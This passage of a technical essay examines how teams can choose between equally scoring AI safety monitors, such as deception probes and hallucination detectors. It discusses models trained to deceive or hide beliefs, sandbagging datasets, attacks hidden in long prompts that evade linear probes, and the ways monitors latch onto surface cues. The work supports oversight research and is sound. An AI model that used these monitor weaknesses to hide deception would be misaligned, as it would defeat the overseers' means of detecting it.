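A test set that labels lies instead of deception also cannot show how a monitor handles statements that are misleading but not false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with such statements.

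### Why specially trained models do not settle it

Researchers can also train a model to deceive, so that they know in advance what it is hiding. Smith and colleagues once hoped this would solve the problem, but they now point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and not necessarily what it believes. A model that learns to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be reacting to the name.

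Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training a model on many invented documents that treat it as true. This doesn't always work, especially if the belief is implausible. If the model also learns to hide the belief, researchers can't confirm it by asking the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice.

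According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Cooney and colleagues found that many earlier models of this kind did not demonstrably hold the beliefs they were supposed to hide. Both good and bad detector results on those models are therefore hard to interpret.

Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden beliefs in their own models' written reasoning. Smith and colleagues explain that if researchers label a case as deceptive only when the model writes down its intention, they cannot test whether a monitor catches deception that never appears in writing. Future models may not need to write out their plans.

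### What to do about uncertain labels

Poor labels make it harder to identify the better monitor. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, a monitor that is right on 95% of cases will appear to be right on 72.5%, and one that is right on 85% will appear to be right on 67.5%, so the better monitor's lead shrinks from 10 points to 5. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they can favour a monitor that relies on the same surface cue as the labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, 46% changed in one setting, where the model judged statements presented as its own.

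Smith and colleagues propose a way to test lie detectors without labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. If giving one of them a lie detector raises its win rate, the detector is useful. They warn that a detector could succeed by learning something specific to the game, such as which player has the role that usually lies, so a useful detector should also work in related games.

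A team could compare two tied monitors in the same way, by giving each to the same player in turn. It would need about 1,500 games with each monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between win rates of 55% and 60%.

Smith and colleagues also want more research on which of a model's beliefs stay the same across contexts, and on agents that take real actions. An agent that says one thing and does another is better evidence of deception than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But cases that arise naturally have many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings. Until there are better examples, a team can base its contract on something observable, such as a report that contradicts the agent's own log. A monitor that passes catches those contradictions, which is useful even if nobody can tell whether the agent meant to deceive.

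### Nobody can list every future shift

The obvious objection to stress tests is that users will eventually do something no test covered. Von Klinski and colleagues give an example. On Gemma-4-31B, the probe trained on conversations about whether the model lied scored at least 0.99 on the bracket test and on two similar tests, one for likely answers and one for a character's private beliefs. It scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, a failure that a team running only the first three tests would have missed.

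A stress test can be worth running even if it covers only some of the ways a monitor might fail. Suppose 5 of 20 tied monitors break a contract that will matter in deployment. A team that picks at random has a 25% chance of choosing one of those five, while a good test for that contract can eliminate them all. The other 15 may still fail in ways nobody has thought of, and because scores on different stress tests are often only weakly related, passing one test is weak evidence that a monitor would pass others.

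## Is a simpler monitor a safer choice?

Suppose several candidates have passed every stress test and still have about the same scores. Picking the simplest one costs nothing, since it takes no labels and no new data. The case for doing so has three steps:

1. The candidates fit the available data equally well.
2. When several rules fit equally well, a simpler one is more likely to capture the real property instead of a surface cue.
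3. The team should therefore deploy the simplest candidate.

A careful check for ties supports step 1. Most of the dispute is about step 2, and its defenders don't always mean the same thing by "simple".

### What "simple" can mean

A simpler monitor can mean one with fewer parameters. A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097, one weight for each of 4,096 activations plus a constant. SAPLMA, the small neural network that Stacey and colleagues used as their standard probe, has about 1.09 million. Even the linear probe has more than twice as many weights as there are examples in their training sets (1,800), so it can usually match any set of training labels, including wrong ones.

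"Simpler" can also mean having smaller weights, which many training methods encourage by penalising the sum of the squared weights. This measure depends on the units of the inputs. In the two-feature monitor from earlier, a cue with three times the range of the real property supplied nine tenths of the score, and choosing the smallest weights gives the same result. If the property had the wider range, choosing the smallest weights would favour the property instead.

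Simplicity can also mean a short description. The rule "flag answers longer than 50 words" is much shorter than a list of 4,097 weights, but it is a terrible hallucination detector. Description length also depends on the language. In a language with a single word for "false", "flag false answers" is even shorter. A standard theorem limits how much changing the language can alter description lengths, but that limit can easily be larger than the difference between two short rules.

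These measures can rank the same monitors differently. A team that wants to choose by simplicity should pick one measure before it looks at the candidates, or it will nearly always find one that favours the monitor it already prefers.

### Why would simpler rules be better?

The usual reason is luck. There are few short rules, so it would be surprising if one of them fitted the data by chance. Suppose a team picks from N rules using n training examples. With 95% confidence, no rule's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than

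√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

With 1,800 examples and 1,000 rules, the margin is about 5 percentage points. If each rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, and the margin grows to 44 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

But a team with validation data has already checked for this kind of luck. A monitor that had only memorised its training labels would do badly on new cases from the same source, so it would not be among the tied candidates. Simplicity can break the tie only if it helps on data from a different source, and the formula covers only data from the same source.

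David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, is also a general objection to preferring simpler monitors. Suppose a monitor reads three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and the training data cover six of them. The other two can be labeled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any monitor, simple or complex, gets one of the two right on average.

The standard reply is that real tasks do not make every labelling equally likely. If they did, labels would look like coin flips, and no monitor could beat chance on inputs it had not seen. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings of 1,000 cases can be described in fewer than 900 bits. Probes regularly score 0.9 or more on held-out data, so their tasks clearly have a lot of structure.

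This reply answers the theorem, but it only justifies preferring orderly rules to arbitrary ones. An answer's length and its truth are both orderly features. If a team has to choose between a monitor that tracks length and one that tracks truth, the reply gives no reason to think the simpler one is right.

### What the theorem on simpler models proves

Semenova and colleagues approach simplicity from another direction. They ask when a simple model as accurate as the complex ones is likely to exist at all. Their main quantity is the Rashomon ratio:

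Rashomon ratio = volume of the Rashomon set / volume of the whole space of models

For a finite list of models, the ratio is the share that fall within the margin of the best one. If 1,000 out of 100,000 models do, the ratio is 1%.

Let F2 be a large class of models and F1 a simpler class inside it, such as linear models with only a few whole-number weights. Let L* be the lowest true loss in F2, meaning the expected loss on new data from the same source. Suppose that at least one model in F1 has a true loss within γ of L*. If no single loss can exceed b, then with probability at least 1 − ε the lowest training loss in F1 lies between

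L* − b√((ln|F1| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n) and L* + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

where |F1| is the number of models in F1. For example, let L* be an error rate of 10%, with γ = 0.01, 10,000 simple models, 1,800 examples and ε = 0.05. The best simple model's training error then lies between 4.0% and 13.9%. The size of F2 does not appear in either limit, so a team that searches only the simple models pays no penalty for the complexity of the larger class.

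Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns true losses, but a large Rashomon ratio makes it more plausible. If F1 were a random sample of 526 models from a class in which 1% are good, it would contain at least one good model with 99.5% probability. Real simple classes are not random samples, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that does not assume random sampling. It requires instead that similar models have similar losses and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of a certain size that fit inside it.

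These results concern whether simple, accurate models exist, and they assume that all the data come from one distribution. For the two-feature monitor, a rule that uses only the cue is simple and fits perfectly, so it is one of those models. The theorem gives a team good reason to look for a simple monitor among equally accurate candidates, but no reason to expect that monitor to transfer better than the others.

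In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the argument without the formulas. Breiman thought that accurate models usually had to be complicated. Rudin replies that if a dataset has many good models, some of them are probably simple, so a large Rashomon set and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity should rarely occur together. She learned this from work on predicting manhole fires in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could also understand the simple model and point out problems in the data.

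Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, where the same input can have different outcomes. She counts computer vision and language processing as non-noisy, and accepts that very complex networks dominate there. It isn't obvious which kind of problem safety monitors face. A name in an answer is either invented or real, but the labels contain mistakes and the activations may not contain enough information to tell which it is. Rudin also expects a simple model to fit on an index card, which rules out a linear probe with thousands of weights.

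### When the surface cue is the simplest rule

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* how a preference for simple rules can lead to the wrong rule. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. In the training data, one digit always appeared with cars and the other with trucks, so either half of the image was enough to get the label right.

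The digits are much easier to tell apart than the photographs. The researchers measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes, and one piece almost separates the two digits. The networks learned to use only the digits. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the pictures, accuracy fell to about chance, although the photographs still contained all the information needed. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference.

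The researchers made the digits match the labels perfectly, and real cues are usually less reliable. But word overlap worked similarly for the hundred copies of BERT, and many cues in monitoring data are just as easy to compute. An answer's length, its format or the words "I do not know" are all much easier to detect than whether the model is lying. If a team suspects that its data contains a cue like this, choosing the simplest candidate could make it more likely that the monitor relies on the cue.

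### Two reporters that agree on every checkable case

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a harder version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers train a reporter, an added component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people can check the answer.

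At least two reporters would pass this training. One translates the AI's own information about the diamond into an answer. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that answer. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and the AI predicted the theft, the translating reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the imitating reporter answers that it is safe. No amount of extra data that people can check would separate the two reporters.

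At first sight, simplicity favours the translator. It only has to find where the AI represents the diamond and read off the answer, while the imitator has to reproduce how people interpret a video, including their mistakes. To use made-up numbers, the translator might take 2,000 bits to describe and the imitator 5,000.

This advantage may not last. An advanced AI might not represent the world in terms of diamonds and vaults, and the translation gets longer the further the AI's concepts are from human ones. The translation might grow to 50,000 bits, while a description of human judgement would stay at about 5,000. The imitator could even get shorter if the AI already predicts how people will react to the video, because it would only have to read off that prediction.

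Christiano and his co-authors also consider penalising reporters that need a lot of computation. The translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached, while the imitator may have to interpret the video from scratch. But the translator can also need a lot of computation if the translation is long.

They want a training method that works in every case they can imagine, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. Such a counterexample does not show that simplicity would usually favor the imitator. For current monitors, the translator may well be simpler, because language models learn from human text and seem to share many human concepts. But current monitors can still learn to imitate their labellers. If the judge that labels the training data makes predictable mistakes, a probe that copies the judge will score higher on validation than one that detects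 hallucinations.

### Why consistency does not solve the problem

A team might hope to identify the truthful candidate by its consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Collin Burns and colleagues built a training method on this idea in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It needs no labels. For each yes-or-no question, the language model reads one version of the text ending in "yes" and another ending in "no". The probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

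(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that always identifies the true answer gets a loss of zero.

Many other probes also have zero loss. One example is a probe that gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question contains the word "banana", and does the reverse when it doesn't. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a zero-loss probe like this exists for any yes-or-no property of the question.

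They also tested this by adding one of two irrelevant words to film reviews at random. Probes trained without labels often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often tracked her opinion. The consistent property a probe learns therefore depends on what stands out in the activations.

Labels would rule out the banana probe, because it would be wrong about half the time, but not a consistent probe for what most people believe, if the labellers believe it too.

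### Do larger probes transfer worse?

The arguments leave open whether simpler monitors do better in practice. Results from Srey and colleagues favour smaller classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the same 128 labelled claims from biographies. The network had a slightly higher AUROC on other claims from the same set (0.737 compared with 0.724), but the linear probe did better on all eight other sets of claims, averaging 0.608 compared with 0.572. Each result comes from one training run, so another seed might change the size of the gap.

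Srey and colleagues found that, on standard benchmarks, larger classifiers helped when the input was a weak feature but added little when it was activations or attention. They conclude that larger classifiers generally do worse on new data, though in an appendix they claim only that such classifiers do not consistently transfer better.

Reducing the number of inputs also helped in their study, but only up to a point. When the answer format changed on Qwen-3-8B, a linear probe that read every layer separately, with about 150,000 inputs, had an AUROC of 0.611. Averaging the layers reduced the inputs to 4,096 and raised the AUROC to 0.640. A monitor using the three numbers that make up internal variance reached 0.746. Single-input probes, the simplest monitors, did worse than that, with AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.66, partly because some learned the wrong direction.

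Stacey and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result, that linear probes can be less robust. They trained several kinds of probe on the same middle-layer activations:

| Probe | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Four-layer network (SAPLMA) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Two-layer network | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
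| Linear, exact solution with weight penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The scores are PRRs, averaged over two language models and three datasets. The two linear probes without a penalty have the same number of parameters, but the one trained by gradient descent scores 0.26 on other tasks and the one solved exactly scores 0.05. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, while the exact solution uses a formula to find the weights with the lowest training error. With more weights than examples, that formula can fit every training label, including wrong ones, which probably explains the low score.

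The exact solutions would never have tied with the other four probes, because they also did badly in-distribution. Those four scored between 0.21 and 0.26 on other tasks. A different seed can easily move such a score by 0.05, so the table is not a good reason to prefer a simple or a complex probe among them.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, make a stronger case for simple probes on familiar data. They took datasets that pair factual answers with hallucinated ones, averaged the activations of each group, and used the difference between the two averages as a single direction. Scoring answers by their position along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834 across three language models and three datasets. Ordinary logistic regression, a linear probe, reached 0.928, and a strong penalty on large weights raised this to 0.952. None of the 12 more elaborate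 designs they tested did better.

When Lee and colleagues removed the direction from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499. This drop is less informative than it sounds, because a linear probe has nothing to learn from once two groups have the same average. The comparison with the 12 other designs is better evidence that extra complexity is unnecessary here.

However, the directions from different datasets were unrelated. A simple rule can therefore describe one dataset very well and still be of little use on the next. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to paired examples, and their datasets do not test what happens when a model writes freely.

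### Pooling can matter more than size

The Gemini experiments contain the most dramatic failure of a simple monitor. Kramár and colleagues hid attack requests in prompts that were mostly harmless code. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99.13% of them. That seems to be strong evidence against linear probes, until one looks at the other designs:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
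|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way. The second keeps a running average that gives the latest token half the weight, and uses the highest value of that average. This change in pooling let it catch nearly all the attacks but also caused many more false alarms.

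The attention probe is larger and more flexible. It passes each token's activations through a small network and learns how much weight to give each token. It still missed most of the long attacks, because the harmless tokens together outweighed the malicious ones. Using the highest weighted average from any ten-token window fixed most of the problem. The best design in the table is therefore fairly complex, but the improvement came from the windows rather than its size.

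This also limits the popular rule of choosing in advance a monitor that averages over tokens. Stacey and colleagues found that averaging over the answer's tokens transferred better to other tasks than reading only the last token, but their answers were short. The long Gemini prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, so a 900-token request would make up only about 0.1% of a typical prompt.

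Even for short answers, the rule has to specify which tokens to average. When Stacey and colleagues included the question's tokens, the PRR fell from 0.58 to 0.33 in-distribution and from 0.25 to 0.06 on other tasks. A team can often choose a suitable rule by considering where the evidence is likely to be. Averaging makes sense if the evidence is spread over the whole answer, but a maximum over short windows makes more sense if the evidence could be in only a few sentences of a long document.

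### Choosing the layer in advance

A rule that a team fixes before seeing any scores cannot suffer from the winner's curse. For layers, the obvious rule is to take the middle one. Another is to take the earliest layer whose validation score is close to the best, on the grounds that later layers add unnecessary processing. Stacey and colleagues published scores for layers at intervals of four in six language models, which makes it possible to compare these rules:

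| Rule | Average PRR on other tasks |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.05 |
| Earliest layer within 0.03 of the best validation score | 0.19 |
| Middle layer | 0.20 |
| Best validation score | 0.23 |
| Best layer in hindsight | 0.25 |

Most of the gain comes from avoiding the last layer. The differences between the next three rules are small enough to be mostly noise, and there is no sign that choosing the earliest good layer helps. The middle-layer rule takes little compute and usually works, with Qwen-2.5-3B as the exception.

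On familiar data, the middle layer also performs almost as well as the best single layer. In the paired datasets of Lee and colleagues, their average AUROCs were 0.941 and 0.952, respectively. Averaging the predictions of probes on the five layers with the best cross-validation scores gave 0.954. The gain over the middle layer is small, but at thresholds where both monitors caught 90% of hallucinations, the five-layer version raised 15–20% fewer false alarms.

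These results seem to conflict with those from Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, where the choice of layer explained little of the variance. The difference is partly because they tested only three layers of Gemma-2-9B. In the six-model averages from Stacey and colleagues, scores on other tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.20 across eight layers. If Stacey and colleagues had tested only the middle layer and the layers four and eight steps later, the scores would have been 0.20, 0.20 and 0.17. The variance between layers would have been about 13 times smaller, and the choice of layer would have looked unimportant.

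The share of variance that the layer explains also depends on how much the other choices vary. The variance across the eight layers is about 0.0027, which would be 73% of the total if all other choices together added 0.001, but only 5% if they added 0.05. Natarajan and colleagues varied their instructions widely, so even a large effect of layer, like the one Al Zami and colleagues found on Llama-3.3-70B, could have been a small part of the total. Before treating the layer as a minor choice, a team should test layers from the whole depth of the model on the kinds of lie it cares about.

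## Can examining what a monitor relies on break a tie?

With the two-feature monitor from earlier, a team could tell the good candidates from the bad ones without new data by checking whether w is above 0.5. Similarly, a team that can see which information each real monitor uses may be able to predict which will transfer, and so break the tie.

None of the thousands of weights in a linear probe is labeled with a concept such as "length" or "truth", so the team needs a way to find out what a pattern of weights responds to.

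### Picking the parts of the activations that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B on 231 role-play answers, 172 of them deceptive. They tested it on three other datasets from the original deception-probe study. In two of these, the model plays a trader who has used inside information, and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. The third contains sandbagging. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the direct questions and 0.606 on sandbagging.

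Yoo and Skapars used principal component analysis to see which parts of the activations were responsible. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For people's heights and weights, the first component would roughly measure overall size and the second would measure build. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 components of the role-play activations. Probes trained on the target datasets using only these components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the components contained the necessary information, but training on role-play had produced the wrong weights.

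Next they searched for components that would transfer. Starting with none, they tried adding each of the 100 in turn, trained a probe on role-play with it, and kept whichever component gave the highest AUROC on labelled target examples. They repeated this until the gain was no more than 0.001, then tested the probe on target examples that the search had not used. The search picked 15 components on average for the reports, 8 for the direct questions and 14 for sandbagging. These small probes did almost as well as probes trained on the target data:

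| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components picked by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components picked with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A team without labels from the new data cannot run this search, so Yoo and Skapars looked for a substitute. They ranked components by how much weight the role-play probe gives them, but the top components transferred about as badly as the original probe. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the target data did worse than chance on sandbagging. That may be because some components separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but in opposite directions, so weights learned from role-play have the wrong sign.

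Yoo and Skapars's last method, shown in the second row of the table, used descriptions of the components. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with instructions to mark down surface cues. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. A probe using these components closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-based search on the reports, and 25% on sandbagging. On the direct questions, the original probe was already good enough that most methods performed about equally well.

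The reports contain only 61 deceptive answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.88 a standard error of about 0.03. The gain of 0.175 is far larger than that, but the gain of 0.056 on sandbagging is less certain. All the results come from one language model and one training dataset, and the researchers did not test whether the model itself uses the components they selected. They used the ratings to build a new probe rather than to choose between finished ones. A team could adapt the method by calculating how much of each candidate's score comes from highly rated components, but no one has tested whether that works.

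### A plausible description can be wrong

The ratings are a reason for caution. The label-based search picked component 9 for both the reports and sandbagging, but GPT-5-mini gave that component a 3 because the component seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of project status. Three other components got different ratings (3, 4 and 6) even though all were described as contrasting denial with admission.

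Several of the top-rated components also concern denial or evasive wording. The lie in the insider trading tests is usually a denial, so a probe that detects denials would transfer well to those tests without detecting deception. It would also flag honest denials, as some of the detectors did in the denied-knowledge test.

Descriptions have worked better when people already knew which cue to look for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier trained to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender matched the profession label perfectly. The researchers split the activations into more interpretable features and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task. This almost eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender, and worked as well as using gender labels to find and remove the 55 features most responsible for it. But recognising that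 a feature responds to female-associated language is fairly easy, whereas deciding whether one responds to deception or only to denial is much harder.

### High accuracy without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from things that merely accompany the concept, using the image network ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe on images with and without horses. They then collected images that the probe wrongly flagged and trained a second probe with these as its "horse" examples. These images contained no horses, only things like the fields where horses tend to stand.

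The second kind of probe identified the real object with 74% accuracy across all 148 objects, compared with 81% for the first kind. Their weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the ordinary probes probably relied on many of the same cues.

Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones lowered the ordinary probes' accuracy from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained with masks showing the object's location were the least accurate on normal images (63.3%) but the most accurate on the altered ones (59.0%). Part of the drop could be due to the pasted backgrounds looking unnatural.

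A team could try something similar with a hallucination detector. It could train a second detector to separate sound answers that the first one wrongly flags from sound answers that it doesn't flag, then test the second detector on real hallucinations. If the second detector catches nearly as many as the first, both are probably responding to something that sound answers can also contain, such as a list of unusual names.

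Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that looking at the highest-scoring images was a poor way to discover such cues, and that maps of which parts of an image raised the score worked better. The maps showed, for example, that probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. An equivalent map is easy to compute for a linear probe that averages over tokens, because its score before the sigmoid is exactly the average of the tokens' separate scores. If the high values always fall on "I do not know", the probe may be relying on that phrase. But the activations at each token also contain information about earlier tokens, so a high value does not prove that the word itself is the cause.

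### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by learning a task from scratch instead of reading a property that the language model has already computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. Its probes identified each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

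| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are tied on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly everything, so its score is much weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

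For a safety monitor, a team could assign a random label to each question in the training data, train the probe on those labels, and test whether it predicts them for new answers to the same questions. If it does this well and the validation set reuses training questions, that kind of probe could have passed validation by recognising the questions.

Comparing selectivity can help a team choose between types of classifier or between layers. It is much less useful for two linear probes on the same layer, because both can memorise about equally well. It also does not reveal cues like answer length, which a very selective probe can still use. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The control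 task assigns random labels by word, and the activations contain information about the word's identity, so a high control score does not have to come from the probe's own learning.

### Changing the activations

Causal tests check whether the language model uses the direction that a probe reads. Researchers add the probe's weights to the model's activations, or remove that direction from them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

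In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared logistic regression with the difference of means as ways to find a direction for truth in a model's activations. The difference of means is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. They trained both on statements about which country a city is in. They then asked Llama 2 models whether statements about Spanish words were true, while shifting the activations along each direction. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

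On the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference of means, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were 0.55 and 0.58. Across both models and all the training sets, the difference of means usually had the larger effect, and many researchers prefer it for that reason.

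A small example shows why difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose the activations are just two numbers. A true statement contributes (1, 0), a false one contributes (−1, 0), and the statement's formality, f, contributes f × (1, 1). If true and false statements are equally formal on average, the difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction for truth. But a probe with those weights scores a statement by truth plus formality, so it rates a very formal falsehood above an informal truth. Logistic regression will tend towards the weights (1, −1), which cancel out formality and classify every statement correctly. But adding (1, −1) to the activations to change truth also lowers formality.

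The best direction for detecting a property can therefore differ from the best one for changing it. A monitor only has to detect.

Removing a probe's direction may not remove the information the probe reads. Jiang (2026) studied this in *Refit the Probe*, mostly using small models that track brackets or determine whether a string has an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a new probe trained on the same layer recovered the original accuracy every time, for example 0.988 compared with 0.987 before. Other directions still carried the information, so neither a large drop in the model's performance nor the absence of one showed whether the model needed it. A sounder test is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pre-trained models, the targeted deletions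 reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while the random deletions reduced it by under 3%. But this tests everything linear probes can read about a property at that layer, so it would give the same result for two tied probes there.

### Do causal directions transfer better?

A causal test can break a tie only if directions that affect the model's behaviour also tend to work on new data, and the evidence for that is poor so far.

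In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, difference-of-means probes transferred about as well as other probes on larger models. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to a training set of "x is larger than y" statements made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but on the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. A direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, yet probes trained on that data did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements.

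Ying and colleagues found that causal effect and transfer gave conflicting rankings of truth directions on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with their general truth direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with most of the narrow directions, which barely transfer, strengthened it. The effects were small (−0.07 and +0.05 in log probability), and the test used factual questions, which resemble the training data for the narrow directions.

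For deception, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC on new data of 0.722 for the best logistic-regression probe and 0.696 for a difference-of-means probe. This gap is hardly a reason to prefer either method. Using a difference of means also does not guarantee a causal effect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference-of-means direction in Gemma-2-2B that perfectly separated questions about real and invented places and things, but adding it to the activations made the model fabricate more answers.

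A monitor may be useful because it detects information that does not affect the model's output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the internal features that made a toxicity probe respond. The probe's average score on Gemma-2-2B fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next word stayed the same for every prompt. A model can represent a quotation as toxic and still produce a harmless continuation, so a causal test based on the next word would wrongly count against the probe.

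### Comparing two candidates directly

Ying and colleagues also found a way to compare probes that predicts transfer very well. The ordinary cosine similarity between two lists of weights treats every direction in the activations equally, including thousands in which the activations hardly vary. They used a version that takes this variation into account:

similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

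Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data, which records how the activations vary together. This similarity between a probe trained on one kind of statement and a probe trained on the target kind explained 98% of the variance in how well the first probe transferred. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

Training the second probe requires labels from the target data, so a team cannot use the method to predict transfer. But the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the new data, which a team can calculate for any two tied candidates on unlabelled traffic. If the correlation is close to 1, the candidates will rank that traffic almost identically and the choice between them hardly matters. A low correlation means they rely on different information, which is worth identifying.

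### What evidence would settle it

To show that inspection can break ties, researchers would need to train many equally accurate monitors, predict from inspection alone which will transfer best, and only then test them on several new datasets. With 50 monitors, a correlation of about 0.28 between predicted and actual performance would be statistically significant.

In Li and colleagues' small Transformers trained on parentheses, attention patterns on familiar data predicted which models would follow the nesting rule on new strings, even though causal analysis suggested that the patterns suppressed the rule. An inspection method can therefore be useful without identifying a cause, as long as its predictions hold up across many models. Nobody has yet shown that such predictions hold up for tied safety monitors.

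A team can treat each description of what a monitor relies on as a hypothesis to stress-test. For example, if a component appears to respond to denials, the team can collect honest denials and lies that contain no denial, then check which of the tied monitors misclassify them.

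## What should be done when several candidates remain?

If three monitors pass every test a team can run and still look equally good, the team can use all three together or pick one by a rule it chose before looking at the scores.

### Flagging when any monitor fires

Running three probes takes little more compute than running one, and the main drawback is more false alarms. Suppose each monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate, their false alarms are independent, and the team flags a case whenever at least one monitor does. A good case passes all three with probability 0.99³, or 0.9703, so the combined false-alarm rate is 2.97%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each monitor's own rate has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/3), or about 0.33%.

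Each monitor misses more bad cases at the stricter threshold, say 30% instead of 20%. If the misses are independent, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of bad cases get past all three, compared with 20% for one monitor at the looser threshold.

Tied monitors rarely make independent mistakes, though. Suppose all three miss the same 20% of bad cases, perhaps because those answers are short and every monitor learned to use length. Each monitor also independently misses an eighth of the remaining bad cases, so its own miss rate is still 30%. Together they miss 20.2% of bad cases, compared with 2.7% if all their mistakes were independent.

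The rule produces fewer false alarms when the monitors flag the same good cases. If three monitors each flag 1% of good cases, and always the same ones, their combined rate is still 1% and they don't need stricter thresholds. A team should therefore measure the combined rate on its good cases and use that to set the thresholds, instead of the formula.

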